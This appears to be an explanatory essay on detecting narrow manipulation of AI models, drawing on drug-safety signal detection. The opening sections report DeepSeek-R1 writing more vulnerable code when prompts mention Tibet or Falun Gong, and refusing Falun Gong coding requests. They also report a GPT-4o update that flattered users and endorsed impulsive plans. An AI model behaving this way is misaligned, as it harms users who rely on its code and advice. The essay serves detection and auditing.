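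Waight and colleagues then gave an older open model, Llama 2 13B, additional training on this kind of news. After training on only 6,400 documents, the model gave answers in Chinese that were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's nearly 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The experiment shows that such text can change a model's answers, but not how large the effect is in a commercial model, which is trained on the same text mixed with a great deal of other material.

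The researchers compared commercial models' answers to the same political questions in Chinese and English. Nine human judges rated the Chinese answer as more favourable to China in 75.3% of comparisons. Across 37 countries, models also tended to describe governments more favourably in the languages of countries with less press freedom. Other differences between languages, such as what people in each country choose to write online, could contribute to these results. The researchers say in Good Authority, a political science publication, that none of their studies proves the claim on its own, but that together they make a strong case.

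None of this requires an attacker. Brandon Stewart, one of the researchers, told Princeton's school of public affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2026) that states may influence models without intending to. A government that censors newspapers to control its own citizens also changes the text that foreign companies use to train their models. An auditor could measure the resulting slant accurately and still be wrong to call it targeted manipulation.

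### Insecure code from DeepSeek-R1

The security company CrowdStrike tested DeepSeek-R1, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, for changes in coding skill rather than in opinions (*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers*, 2025). The researchers ran the model themselves, so filters in DeepSeek's app could not affect the results.

The researchers wrote 50 programming tasks and added to the instructions a few irrelevant words about who the code was for, such as a financial institution based in Taiwan. They used 121 versions of the instructions, including one without any added words. Each model received every task five times in every version, so it produced 250 answers per version and 30,250 in total. Another language model graded the security of the code. On 85 answers that a person also graded, it identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy.

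DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time when no extra words were added to its instructions. When the instructions mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet, the rate of severe vulnerabilities rose to 27.2%. The increase is 8.2 percentage points, or 43% of the original rate, which CrowdStrike rounds up to "almost 50%".

CrowdStrike could compare its results with the same model's ordinary rate, measured without the added words. The Pravda tests had no such baseline. CrowdStrike also tested other models, including two from Western companies, with 70 billion and 120 billion parameters. It found that a smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers often had even stronger biases. DeepSeek-R1 refused 45% of the time to write code for Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, while Western models almost always agreed.

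The Tibet result could be due to chance. If the baseline also rests on 250 answers, and the answers are independent, a difference this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time. On average, 120 comparisons with the baseline would produce three or four such differences even if the added words had no effect. Mentioning an industrial control system may also have affected the answers, regardless of any mention of Tibet.

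The wider pattern is more convincing. CrowdStrike reports significantly less secure code after mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, all sensitive subjects for the Chinese government. Its word lists suggest that each subject appeared in 12 settings, or 3,000 answers. The company doesn't give combined rates for each subject, which would be much better evidence than a single striking example.

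CrowdStrike thinks DeepSeek probably didn't train the model to write insecure code. Chinese law requires AI services to follow "core socialist values", and training the model to comply may have taught it to associate certain groups with bad things. Those associations could then have affected the code it writes. Researchers call this kind of side effect emergent misalignment. CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to determine the cause, so the result is evidence of a narrow change in behaviour but not of sabotage.

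A coding benchmark would be very unlikely to detect this change. If one request in 10,000 mentioned such a subject, the overall rate of vulnerable code would rise by less than 0.001 percentage points. A tester who already suspected the right words would need about 410 answers with them and 410 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. A single insecure program would be weak evidence, because it would be about 1.4 times as likely with the change as without it.

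### Two accidents that passed routine tests

Deliberate manipulation of a commercial chatbot is hard to confirm, but companies have admitted to accidental changes that their own tests missed. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made the model flatter users excessively and endorse their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

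In its account of what went wrong, OpenAI said the usual tests had looked good and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it anyway, partly because no test in its release process specifically measured flattery. OpenAI thought several changes had combined to cause the problem, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People may well give a thumbs-up to an answer that flatters them, so user satisfaction was a poor measure of this fault.

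In August and early September 2025, three faults in the systems that run Anthropic's Claude models made some answers worse. Part of the problem was that these answers were mixed in with many normal ones. One fault sent requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first, but a routine change increased this to 16% in the worst hour. Another sometimes inserted Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third caused errors in how the software picked each next word.

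If the misdirected requests had failed 20 percentage points more often than usual (an invented figure), the average at the start would have fallen by only 0.16 points, less than half the standard error of a 10,000-question benchmark with a score of 80%. The misdirection affected a larger share of users than of requests. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server.

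Anthropic said its evaluations didn't capture the decline users were reporting, in part because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and can still reach a correct final answer. It also said it had relied too much on noisy evaluations. The three faults produced different symptoms on different hardware, which looked like random variation, and privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations users complained about.

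In both cases users noticed faults that routine tests had missed. A narrow manipulation would be harder to notice. Flattery can appear in almost any conversation, and Thai characters in an English answer are obviously wrong, but someone who receives a slightly slanted answer about one medicine has no such sign of a problem and may never compare the answer with anyone else's.

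## How drug safety finds harms that trials miss

Patients who suffer a rare side effect are in much the same position. Each sees only one case, and most illnesses that a medicine can cause also have other causes. Since the 1960s, drug regulators have collected such cases and looked for patterns in them. This is part of pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of medicines for harms, especially after they go on sale.

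### Good on average, harmful to a few

A clinical trial usually compares the average outcome of people who take a drug with that of people who don't. A drug can improve the average and still injure some of the people who take it. Suppose a heart drug prevents 20 deaths per 1,000 patients and destroys the liver of 1 patient in 10,000 (invented figures). A trial would find, correctly, that the drug saves lives. But if 3,000 people took the drug in the trial, there would be a 74% chance that none had the liver injury. Once a million people had taken the drug, about 100 would have had the injury.

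If a trial of 3,000 people finds no cases of a harm, the rule of three shows only that the harm's rate is probably below 1 in 1,000. A single case of liver failure in that trial would be weak evidence that the drug caused it, since it could be a coincidence. In *Age-stratified safety signal mining of ADHD medications in pediatric populations*, Qin and Chen (2026) also give 1 in 1,000 as the rate below which trials lack the power to detect a harm. They add that trials in children typically cover narrow age ranges and follow the children for a limited time.

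Companies eventually withdraw about 4% of new drugs because of serious harms that pre-approval trials did not reveal, according to *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026). How soon anyone notices such a harm depends greatly on what it looks like, as two of the best-known drug disasters show.

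### Thalidomide

The German company Chemie Grünenthal introduced thalidomide as a sedative in the late 1950s, and doctors soon also prescribed it for morning sickness. It went on sale in 46 countries and caused severe malformations in over 10,000 children (Vargesson, 2015, *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis*). The best-known of these is phocomelia, in which the long bones of a limb are short or missing, so the hand or foot grows close to the trunk.

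The Australian obstetrician William McBride linked thalidomide to birth defects in 1961, after three babies with extremely rare abnormalities were born at one hospital within weeks, according to EDSITEment, an educational website. That December, he wrote to *The Lancet* that one in five women who had used the drug in early pregnancy had given birth to a severely malformed child. In Germany, the paediatrician Widukind Lenz found that 41 of 46 mothers of babies with phocomelia had taken it, according to Sydney University Press. The number of cases also differed sharply between countries. West Germany had thousands and East Germany none, while Canada had over 150 and the United States, where an official had held up the drug's approval, had almost none.

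The James Lind Library's *Thalidomide an unanticipated adverse effect* explains that three babies were enough to raise the alarm because the defect thalidomide caused was otherwise almost unheard of. Vargesson notes that all the malformations can occur without thalidomide, but rarely together, so the combination is stronger evidence of the drug's involvement than any one of them. The drug still stayed on sale for about four years. Most doctors would have seen one case at most, and the pattern was not obvious until somebody saw several together.

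### Rofecoxib

Rofecoxib, which the American company Merck sold as Vioxx, was a painkiller used mainly for arthritis. More than 80 million people took it between 1999 and September 2004, when Merck withdrew it because it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes. A doctor whose elderly patient had a heart attack had little reason to suspect a painkiller. Rheumatic disease also raises the risk of a heart attack by itself, as Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues (2018) point out in *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*

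One of Merck's own trials, VIGOR, showed signs of this harm. It compared rofecoxib with an older painkiller, naproxen, in 8,076 patients. According to *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors*, a history of this group of drugs, rofecoxib roughly halved the number of serious stomach and gut injuries, as intended. But 0.5% of patients on rofecoxib had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% on naproxen, or about 20 people against 4 if the groups were equal in size. The investigators suggested that naproxen protected the heart, and without a placebo group the trial couldn't rule this out. A later trial with a placebo group found 16 extra heart attacks or strokes per 1,000 patients on rofecoxib.

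The total harm was probably very large, though estimates differ. David Graham, a safety researcher at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), told the Senate that rofecoxib had caused between 88,000 and 139,000 extra cases in the United States, if the risk was as high as in Merck's trials (Graham, 2004, *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH*). His own study of patient records estimated nearly 28,000. His superior at the FDA disputed his figures at the same hearing (Los Angeles Times, 2004).

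The harm may even have been visible in national statistics. *The Tell-Tale Heart* reports that hospital stays for heart attacks rose by 18.5% while rofecoxib was on the market, but stays for appendicitis and pneumonia did not follow the same pattern. Around 2000, however, doctors also adopted a broader definition of a heart attack and more sensitive blood tests, which could explain part of the rise.

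Researchers needed comparison groups to separate Vioxx's effect from other causes of heart attacks. Graham's study used the records of 1.39 million patients, including 26,748 on Vioxx and 40,405 on a rival drug, Celebrex. It found that high doses of Vioxx tripled the risk of a heart attack or sudden cardiac death (KFF Health News, *FDA Silenced Expert on Safety Warnings for Vioxx, Sen. Grassley Says*).

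Patadia and colleagues later asked how early such records could have revealed the problem. In a network of European databases covering 30 million people, heart attacks were already 4.5 times as frequent during rofecoxib use as without it in the third quarter of 2000. That figure is probably too high, because the method didn't adjust for other differences between users and non-users, and the estimate later settled at around 2. Even if researchers at the time had waited six months to a year for the data, the warning would have come about three years before the withdrawal.

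Moslemzadeh and colleagues avoided comparing users with non-users by studying only British patients who had taken rofecoxib at some point. They used two designs:

- They matched 3,218 patients who had a first heart attack, stroke or heart failure with similar patients who hadn't. Current use of rofecoxib carried an 18% higher risk than past use, and the difference was first detectable three years after the launch.
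- They also compared each patient's use of the drug just before the event with the same patient's use earlier. This cancels out everything about a person that stays the same, such as sex or family history. It gave an 83% higher risk, first detectable after two years.

The second result may be partly an artefact. Rofecoxib was new and its use was growing, so any patient was more likely to be taking it late in the period than early, whether or not it did any harm. The estimate also depended on the comparison group, with the same records giving an 18% increase with one and an 83% increase with the other.

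### The ordinary rate

The difference between the two disasters is mainly a difference in the ordinary rate, *b*, which for a drug is how often the event happens to people who don't take it. Suppose two drugs are equally harmful in the sense that each injures one extra user in 1,000, and *m* is the total rate among users. The figures are again invented:

| | Drug that causes a rare defect | Drug that causes heart attacks |
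|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rate, *b* | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Rate among users, *m* | 101 in 100,000 | 1.1 in 100 |
| Likelihood ratio of one case, *m*/*b* | 101 | 1.1 |
| People needed to detect the harm | About 3,000 users | About 163,000 users and as many non-users |

With 3,000 users, there is an 80% chance of seeing at least two cases of the rare defect, while the ordinary rate would produce only 0.03 cases on average. Two cases would be very hard to dismiss as chance, and doctors don't need a control group if they know roughly how rare the defect is. The number for heart attacks comes from the usual formula for comparing two groups, with the same 80% chance of detecting the harm. Detecting the heart attacks takes over 100 times as many people, although both drugs injure the same number of users.

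A single baby with the rare defect is therefore strong evidence against the first drug, but a single heart attack is almost no evidence against the second. Even a large harm can be hard to detect if it adds to something that already happens often.

### Voluntary reports

After thalidomide, several countries set up systems for reporting suspected side effects, such as Britain's Yellow Card scheme. Doctors, pharmacists, patients and companies now send in these reports. By 2010, the World Health Organization's database, VigiBase, held over nine million reports from more than 100 countries. Qin and Chen counted about 15.7 million cases in the FDA's database, FAERS, for 2014 to 2024 after removing duplicates.

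Spontaneous reporting systems cover every medicine on sale and don't require anyone to decide in advance which harms to look for. In *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues (2024) consider them the best source for serious events that are rare but often caused by drugs when they do occur, such as torsade de pointes, a dangerous heart rhythm. For common events like heart attacks and cancer, they recommend health records instead.

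Voluntary reports don't include a count of users, which is their largest gap. Twelve reports about a drug could come from 1,000 users or from a million, so nobody can calculate the risk from the reports alone. Most harms also go unreported. Moslemzadeh and colleagues estimate that over 90% are missing, even for serious reactions. Some harms appear more than once, because a doctor, a patient and a company may all report the same case.

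People also report more after publicity. VigiBase eventually received 2,422 reports of heart attacks in people taking rofecoxib. Patadia and colleagues found that 93% of these heart attacks happened before the drug's withdrawal, but people reported them only afterwards. They suspect that lawsuits prompted many of the reports. The statistical signal in VigiBase first crossed the usual threshold in the last quarter of 2004, just after the withdrawal, and reached its first peak in 2006, when nobody was taking the drug.

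Their comparison may be somewhat unfair to voluntary reporting. The three VigiBase search terms they list include "acute myocardial infarction" but not plain "myocardial infarction", the term many people would use to report a heart attack. If they left it out of the search, they could have missed early reports. Publicity about one drug can also affect reports about related drugs. Cutroneo and colleagues note that after a company withdrew the cholesterol drug cerivastatin because it caused severe muscle damage, reports of muscle damage from similar drugs increased.

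### The two-by-two table

Without a count of users, regulators compare a drug's reports with the reports about other drugs. They look for disproportionality, which means that an event makes up a larger share of one product's reports than of other products' reports. For each pair of a drug and an event, they sort all reports in the database into four groups. In this invented example, the event is liver failure:

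| | Liver failure | Other events | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug of interest | *A* = 12 | *B* = 388 | 400 |
| All other drugs | *C* = 500 | *D* = 99,500 | 100,000 |
| Total | 512 | 99,888 | *N* = 100,400 |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) divides the event's share of the drug's reports by its share of other drugs' reports:

PRR = [*A*/(*A* + *B*)] / [*C*/(*C* + *D*)] = 0.03 / 0.005 = 6.

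The reporting odds ratio (ROR) does the same with odds instead of shares:

ROR = (*A* × *D*) / (*B* × *C*) = (12 × 99,500) / (388 × 500) ≈ 6.2.

The information component (IC) compares the observed number of reports, *O* = *A*, with the number *E* that would be expected if the drug and the event had nothing to do with each other. The version in R Documentation's *Information component*, a manual page for statistical software, is

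IC = log₂[(*O* + 0.5) / (*E* + 0.5)], where *E* = (*A* + *B*)(*A* + *C*)/*N*.

Here *E* is 400 × 512 / 100,400, or about 2.04, so the IC is log₂(12.5/2.54), or about 2.3. An IC of 0 means the number of reports matches expectation, and each additional point doubles the ratio of observed to expected reports, so 2.3 corresponds to a ratio of about 4.9. Without the 0.5 added to both the observed and expected counts, the IC would be about 2.6.

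A lecture handout from Uppsala University shows that all three measures are ratios of *A* to an expected count. In the example, that count is *C*(*A* + *B*)/(*C* + *D*) = 2.0 for the PRR and *BC*/*D* = 1.95 for the ROR. All three measures therefore compare 12 observed reports with about 2 expected ones.

A common rule counts a PRR as a signal if it is at least 2, there are at least three reports, and a chi-square test gives at least 4. The example gives about 44 on that test. For the ROR, the usual rule is that the lower end of the 95% confidence interval must be above 1. The standard formula for the interval is

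exp[ln(ROR) ± 1.96 × √(1/*A* + 1/*B* + 1/*C* + 1/*D*)],

which gives 3.4 to 11.0. Most of this uncertainty comes from the 12 reports in *A*, because 1/12 is by far the largest of the four fractions.

The comparison also corrects for some gaps in voluntary reporting. If people report everything about this drug twice as often as they report other drugs, *A* and *B* both double and the ROR stays the same. It also stays the same if people report liver failure three times as often as other events, because *A* and *C* both triple. Uniform under-reporting doesn't change the ratio either, but it leaves fewer reports, which widens the interval.

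Publicity linking this drug to liver failure does change the ratio, because it increases only *A*. If a newspaper story raised the number of those reports from 12 to 36, the PRR would rise from 6 to 17 even though the drug was no more dangerous.

### Why Bayesian methods shrink small counts

A regulator who searches a whole database has to examine a table for every pair of drug and event type. Suling and Pigeot (2012), in *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data*, give the example of a database with 15,000 drugs and 15,000 types of event, which makes 225 million pairs. Most pairs have few reports or none, and a single report can look alarming when the expected count is very small. If a pair has one report where 0.01 were expected, the ratio of observed to expected reports is 100. A pair with 100 reports where one was expected has the same ratio but much stronger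 evidence behind it.

Adding one half to both the observed and expected counts in the IC formula separates these cases. The first ratio drops from 100 to 1.5/0.51, or about 2.9, and the second only to 100.5/1.5, or 67. This adjustment is called shrinkage. In Bayesian terms, it starts by assuming that the ratio is probably near 1, and gives that assumption as much weight as half a report where half a report was expected. As reports accumulate, the data outweigh the assumption. With the usual 95% interval, one or two reports cannot produce a signal under this formula, however low the expected count.

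The empirical Bayes geometric mean (EBGM), the measure in the FDA's main detection method, uses the whole database to set how strongly to shrink. The method assumes that each pair has a true ratio *λ*, and that the number of reports varies by chance around *λE*. It estimates how common different values of *λ* are across all the pairs, then combines this estimate with a pair's own count to get a distribution of *λ* for that pair. The EBGM is the geometric mean of that pair's distribution, and EB05 is the value that *λ* exceeds with 95% probability. The usual threshold is an EB05 of at least 2. The table for the liver example is not enough to calculate its EBGM, which also depends on all the other pairs in the database.

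When a drug-event pair has few reports, the other pairs provide most of the information and pull its EBGM strongly towards the average, an effect that is slight when there are many reports. A real harm with few reports therefore takes longer to cross the threshold. *Safety assessment of sapropterin dihydrochloride* describes the PRR and ROR as better at catching true harms, and the Bayesian methods as better at avoiding false signals.

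Even without shrinkage, the measures can disagree because they use different comparisons. Qin and Chen's highest-ranked signal, for obesity in adolescents taking long-acting clonidine, rested on 19 reports. The PRR was 473 and the ROR was 516, but the EBGM was only 21. The ROR's confidence interval, 69 to 3,874, is so wide that the other drugs must have had only one report of obesity between them. The PRR and ROR compare clonidine with those other drugs, so they depend heavily on that one report. The EBGM's expected count also includes clonidine's own 19 reports and comes to about 0.8, so the ratio of observed to expected reports was only about 25 before any shrinkage.

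### Masking

Because other drugs' reports set the expected rate, a flood of reports about one of them can hide a signal about another. This is called masking. Suppose that a different drug becomes notorious for liver failure and the database in the example receives 5,000 more reports of it. None of them concerns the drug of interest, which still has 12 reports among 400. The other drugs now have 5,500 among 105,000, so

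PRR = 0.03 / (5,500/105,000) ≈ 0.6.

The IC falls from 2.3 to −0.8, so a drug that had six times the expected share of liver failure now appears to have less than expected. About 1,000 of the notorious drug's 5,000 reports would have been enough to hide the signal, because they would bring the PRR below the usual threshold of 2. If an analyst removes all 5,000, the PRR returns to 6. Cutroneo and colleagues recommend repeating the analysis without the dominant drug's reports whenever masking seems likely.

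*Glucocorticoid-centered drug spectrum of non-jaw osteonecrosis* measures masking in real reports to the FDA about osteonecrosis, the death of bone tissue. It used 34 drugs with no known link to the condition as negative controls. Without masking, their reporting odds ratios (RORs) should have been around 1, but all 34 were below 1, with a median of 0.16. Drugs that slow bone loss and some HIV drugs involved in lawsuits accounted for 58% of all cases. Removing every report that listed them as suspected causes raised the median to 0.38, and removing steroid reports as well raised it to 0.44. Other drugs linked to the condition may explain much of the remaining gap, but people who take the control drugs may also have a lower underlying risk.

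Masking this strong is probably unusual in a large database, because a few drugs seldom account for most reports of an event. It is a greater risk in a small comparison group, where a drug can even hide its own signal. The ADHD drug methylphenidate made up 51% of the reports in Qin and Chen's main analysis, and they found no strong signals for it. They required an EB05 of at least 2 for a strong signal. But the expected count includes methylphenidate's own reports, so even an event reported only with methylphenidate would have a ratio of observed to expected reports of just 1/0.51, or about 1.95. The drug could hardly have produced a strong signal in this comparison, whatever its side effects. Qin and Chen also found no strong signals when they compared it with all reports about children, which is much more informative.

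### What a signal justifies

A signal is a pattern in the data that suggests but does not prove a harm, and that calls for investigation. After finding one, reviewers check whether the drug's official information already lists the reaction. They then read the individual reports, looking for duplicates, other possible causes, and whether the timing makes sense. If they still suspect the drug, researchers can test the link in health records or a trial. Cutroneo and colleagues know of no regulatory action based only on a published disproportionality analysis.

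Research on the antibiotic chloramphenicol is an early example of how suspicion can lead to a proper comparison. In 1959 a doctor named Sutherland described three newborns who turned grey and died after chloramphenicol injections, and hoped that others would publish similar observations. Another team did so the same year. They compared babies given chloramphenicol with babies given other antibiotics or none, and found the ashen colour more often after chloramphenicol.

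A high ratio can have causes other than the drug. Diabetes increases the risk of pancreatitis, so a harmless diabetes drug could still have a high ratio for pancreatitis. Comparing it with other diabetes drugs helps, but this kind of comparison can hide real harms. A cancer drug that damages the heart, for example, may look normal next to other cancer drugs that do the same. Cutroneo and colleagues therefore advise starting with the whole database and using narrower comparisons as an additional check.

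Other medicines taken at the same time could also be the cause. Clonidine's strongest signals in adolescents included obesity and raised levels of the hormone prolactin. Some antipsychotics cause both, so both signals could have come from adolescents who took one alongside clonidine.

The ratio also doesn't estimate risk. A PRR of 6 doesn't mean that users are six times as likely to have liver failure. If the manufacturer in the example halved the drug's other side effects, *B* would fall from 388 to 194 and the PRR would rise from 6 to almost 12, although the drug would be safer overall and no worse for the liver. When researchers compared such ratios with risks measured in trials and other studies, they found only weak to moderate correlations. Ranking drugs by their ratios is therefore a mistake, but it is common. Cutroneo and colleagues cite a review of 100 published analyses, many of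 which overstated the evidence for a causal link or compared the safety of different drugs.

### Performance against known harms

Voluntary reports find real harms. Of 228 safety warnings issued in the United States, 87 (38%) began with a signal in the FDA's database and 81 (36%) with a randomized trial, according to research cited in *A stratification method based on clustering*. Reports therefore add a great deal to what trials find, but these figures don't measure how many harms both missed.

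The FDA also publishes a list of potential signals from its database. Cutroneo and colleagues report that most of them led to regulatory action, such as a change to the drug's official information. FDA staff had already reviewed these signals, so the success rate reflects the whole process, not just the formulas. By contrast, most analyses that academics publish are not confirmed by later research.

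To test the formulas, researchers apply them to drugs whose effects are already known and count the mistakes. Two common measures are sensitivity, the share of real harms that produce a signal, and positive predictive value, the share of signals that are real. *Time to onset in statistical signal detection revisited* treats a signal as true if the drug's official information lists the reaction and as false if it doesn't. This is convenient, but a signal for a real harm not yet recognized would count as a mistake, even though signal detection is meant to find such harms.

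Publicity can distort these tests in the other direction. By 2006 rofecoxib had an EB05 of 48. A test that ignored dates would count this as a great success, even though the signal came too late to help anyone. *A time-indexed reference standard of adverse drug reactions* records when each reaction became known, so researchers can score a method using only earlier reports.

In simulated data, researchers know which harms are real. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2012), in *Exploration of the Association Rules Mining Technique for the Signal Detection*, generated databases of about 108,000 reports in which 10% of the drug-event pairs were true harms, with relative risks of 10, 4.9, 1.5 and 1.2. Weaker harms are much harder to find. An 80% chance that the lower end of the reporting odds ratio's confidence interval exceeds 1 requires roughly (2.8/ln *R*)² reports of the event with the drug, where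 *R* is the true ratio. That is only three or four reports for a ratio of 4.9, but about 48 for 1.5 and about 240 for 1.2.

By this formula, a drug that doubles the risk of heart attacks should produce a signal after about 16 reports, if people report heart attacks as readily as other events. Rofecoxib roughly doubled the risk, and far more than 16 of its users had heart attacks. The main obstacle was that hardly anyone suspected the drug and sent in a report, which a better formula would not have changed.

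Most pairs of a drug and an event are unrelated, so most signals are false, as with the knowledge-graph check on medical claims. With invented rates for illustration, if 1% of pairs were real harms and a method flagged 70% of those and 5% of the others, only about one signal in eight would be real.

Qin and Chen tried to limit false signals by requiring four measures to agree, which left 100 strong signals out of 2,679 pairs. Requiring agreement is stricter than using any one measure, but much weaker than four independent confirmations, because all four measures use the same table of counts. If publicity or a second medicine distorts the counts, it can distort all four measures at once.

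Negative controls can also give false reassurance. None of the 34 control drugs in the osteonecrosis study produced a false signal, but masking had pushed their ratios so low that a moderate real harm from one of them could also have gone unnoticed. A test of a detection method therefore needs drugs with known harms as well as harmless ones.

If these methods were applied to a language model, the product would be one version of the model, and the event would be one kind of bad output on one topic, such as playing down a medicine's side effects.

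## Searching many subgroups repeatedly while limiting false alarms

Counting bad outputs separately for each topic can reveal a narrow manipulation that an average would hide, but it requires many tests. If a team tracks five kinds of bad output on 100 topics in 20 languages, it has 10,000 combinations to test. Even if nobody has manipulated the model, testing each combination at the conventional 5% significance level will produce about 500 false alarms.

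Testing the same cell repeatedly also adds false alarms. With 30 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. In practice, each new test usually includes all the earlier data, so the results are correlated and the chance is lower. For 30 equally spaced tests on a growing dataset, it is a little under 30%.

### Two ways to limit false alarms

The Bonferroni correction limits the chance of even one false alarm. It divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so with 10,000 cells, a cell raises an alarm only if its p-value is below 0.000005.

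The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of alarms that are false. The tester chooses a tolerable share *q*, ranks the *K* p-values from smallest to largest, and finds the highest rank *i* at which the p-value is at most *iq*/*K*. The tester then flags the cell at that rank and every cell with a smaller p-value.

Both methods miss many real changes. Suppose that 100 of the 10,000 cells have really changed, each by enough that a single test at the 5% level would have 80% power. On average, the results would be:

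| Rule | p-value needed | Real changes found, of 100 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% level in every cell | 0.05 | 80 | 495 |
| Benjamini-Hochberg, *q* = 10% | About 0.0002 | 18 | 2 |
| Bonferroni, 5% overall | 0.000005 | 4 | 0.05 |

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure does better than Bonferroni here because many cells have changed, and each cell it flags loosens the limit for the next. It would help much less against a targeted manipulation that affects a single cell, because that cell's p-value would normally have to be below *q*/*K*, or 0.00001, which is only twice the Bonferroni limit.

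Under Bonferroni, each cell would need about 3.7 times as many observations to restore power to 80%. That is a modest increase for running 10,000 tests instead of one, especially since averaging over a whole benchmark can multiply the required number of questions by a million.

### The tree-based scan statistic

Bonferroni treats every cell as a separate test, but a drug may cause several related illnesses, each too rare to stand out. The tree-based scan statistic searches for such patterns across both individual diagnoses and groups of related ones. The statistician Martin Kulldorff proposed it in 2003 to study deaths from occupational disease, according to *Mapping the applications and methodological characteristics of the TreeScan method in pharmacovigilance* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026).

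The search uses a medical classification shaped like a tree. *Drug Adverse Event Detection in Health Plan Data* gives the example of paralytic ileus, a condition in which the bowel stops moving food along. This is a single leaf of the tree, and it belongs to one of the largest branches, diseases of the digestive system. In its simplest form, the search works as follows:

1. For each leaf, count the cases *c* among people who took the drug, and calculate the number *e* that would be expected if the drug were harmless.
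2. For each branch, add up *c* and *e* over all its leaves.
3. Give every leaf and branch with more cases than expected the score *c* ln(*c*/*e*) − (*c* − *e*), and note the highest score in the tree.
4. Simulate 9,999 datasets in which the drug is harmless, repeat the search in each one, and note its highest score.
5. Rank the real dataset's highest score among all 10,000. The p-value is its rank divided by 10,000.

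The score is a log-likelihood ratio. It assumes that case counts follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for independent rare events. The ratio compares the probability of *c* cases if the drug multiplies the ordinary rate by exactly *c*/*e* with their probability if the drug has no effect. With 10 cases where 2 were expected, the score is

10 × ln(10/2) − (10 − 2) ≈ 8.1,

so 10 cases are about 3,300 times as probable if the drug makes the illness five times as common. This overstates the evidence, because the factor of five was chosen to fit the data and the search may have picked this diagnosis out of thousands.

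The simulations correct for both problems because each simulated dataset goes through the same search. At the 5% level, the threshold is the 500th highest of the 10,000 simulated scores. Branches overlap with their own leaves, so their scores tend to rise and fall together. The simulations account for this overlap, while a Bonferroni correction would count each branch as an additional independent test and set the threshold too strictly.

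Searching at every level helps when a harm is spread over several diagnoses. If five related diagnoses each have 4 cases where 2 were expected, each scores only 0.8. The branch that contains them has 20 cases where 10 were expected, and scores 3.9. But the classification determines which groups the search can find. If the five diagnoses were in distant parts of the tree, any branch containing all of them would also contain many unrelated illnesses, which would dilute the excess.

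### How well the tree scan controls false alarms

In *Comparison of Data Mining Methods for the Signal Detection*, Park, Jung and colleagues (2020) compared the tree scan with the disproportionality measures that regulators use on voluntary reports. They simulated databases of 300,000 reports with 500 drugs and 300 types of event, and scored each branch against the rest of the tree.

When no drug caused any harm, the reporting odds ratio produced at least one false alarm in 99.9% of the databases, even though an alarm required the lower end of the ratio's confidence interval to exceed 2. The tree scan did so in 5.2%, close to the intended 5%. The empirical Bayes method used by the FDA produced no false alarms.

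The stricter methods also missed more harms. In one test, 3% of the event types were real harms that the drug made 1.2 to 4 times as common:

| Method | Real harms found | Share of signals that were real |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting odds ratio | 32% | 32% |
| Tree scan | 11% | 96% |
| Empirical Bayes | 0.5% | 100% |

The tree scan seems the best compromise of the three here, although it missed almost nine harms in ten. It found 44% when the harms could be up to ten times as common as usual.

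Expected counts can also cause problems when comparison groups are small. Li and colleagues describe a simulation study in which small comparison groups had no cases of some rare outcomes, so the expected count was zero. This led to false alarms or forced the researchers to drop those outcomes, although rare outcomes are a main reason to run such a search.

### Searching after COVID-19 boosters

In *Tree-based data mining for safety assessment of first COVID-19 booster doses*, Yih, Daley and colleagues (2023) searched for harms that nobody had specified in advance. They used the Vaccine Safety Datalink, a network of American healthcare organizations that share patient records with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The main analyses covered about 2.5 million Pfizer-BioNTech and 1.9 million Moderna boosters.

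Their version of the scan searched for clusters in time as well as in the tree of diagnoses. They followed each person for 56 days and examined every interval of 2 to 28 days, a total of 1,134 intervals for each diagnosis. To preserve statistical power, they skipped the broadest and most specific levels of the tree. They also set the significance level at 1% instead of 5%.

The scan found a cluster of hives after the Moderna booster. Of 519 cases, 283 occurred on days 11 to 15, compared with about 46 if the cases had been spread evenly over the 56 days. The p-value was 0.0001, the smallest possible with 9,999 simulations. Doctors had already described this delayed reaction, so the cluster is probably real. It shows that the scan can find a harm without anyone specifying which diagnosis or days to examine.

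The same search did not flag myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle that is a known rare side effect of these vaccines. Eight of the 20 cases after the Pfizer-BioNTech booster occurred on days 3 and 4, when fewer than one would be expected if cases were spread evenly. The score was 13.0, but the p-value was 0.0163, above the limit of 0.01. An ordinary binomial test planned in advance for only myocarditis on those two days would have given a p-value of about 2 in 10 million.

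A broad search therefore can't replace specific tests for harms that people already suspect. The Datalink uses both, with weekly checks of a short list of outcomes alongside the wider scans.

### Testing the same cell every week

The weekly checks need a threshold that allows for repeated looks at the same outcome. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, from the 1940s, provides one, but the user must specify the size of the increase in risk in advance. The maximized version, MaxSPRT, instead uses whatever increase best fits the data so far. Its score is again *c* ln(*c*/*e*) − (*c* − *e*), where *c* and *e* are now running totals.

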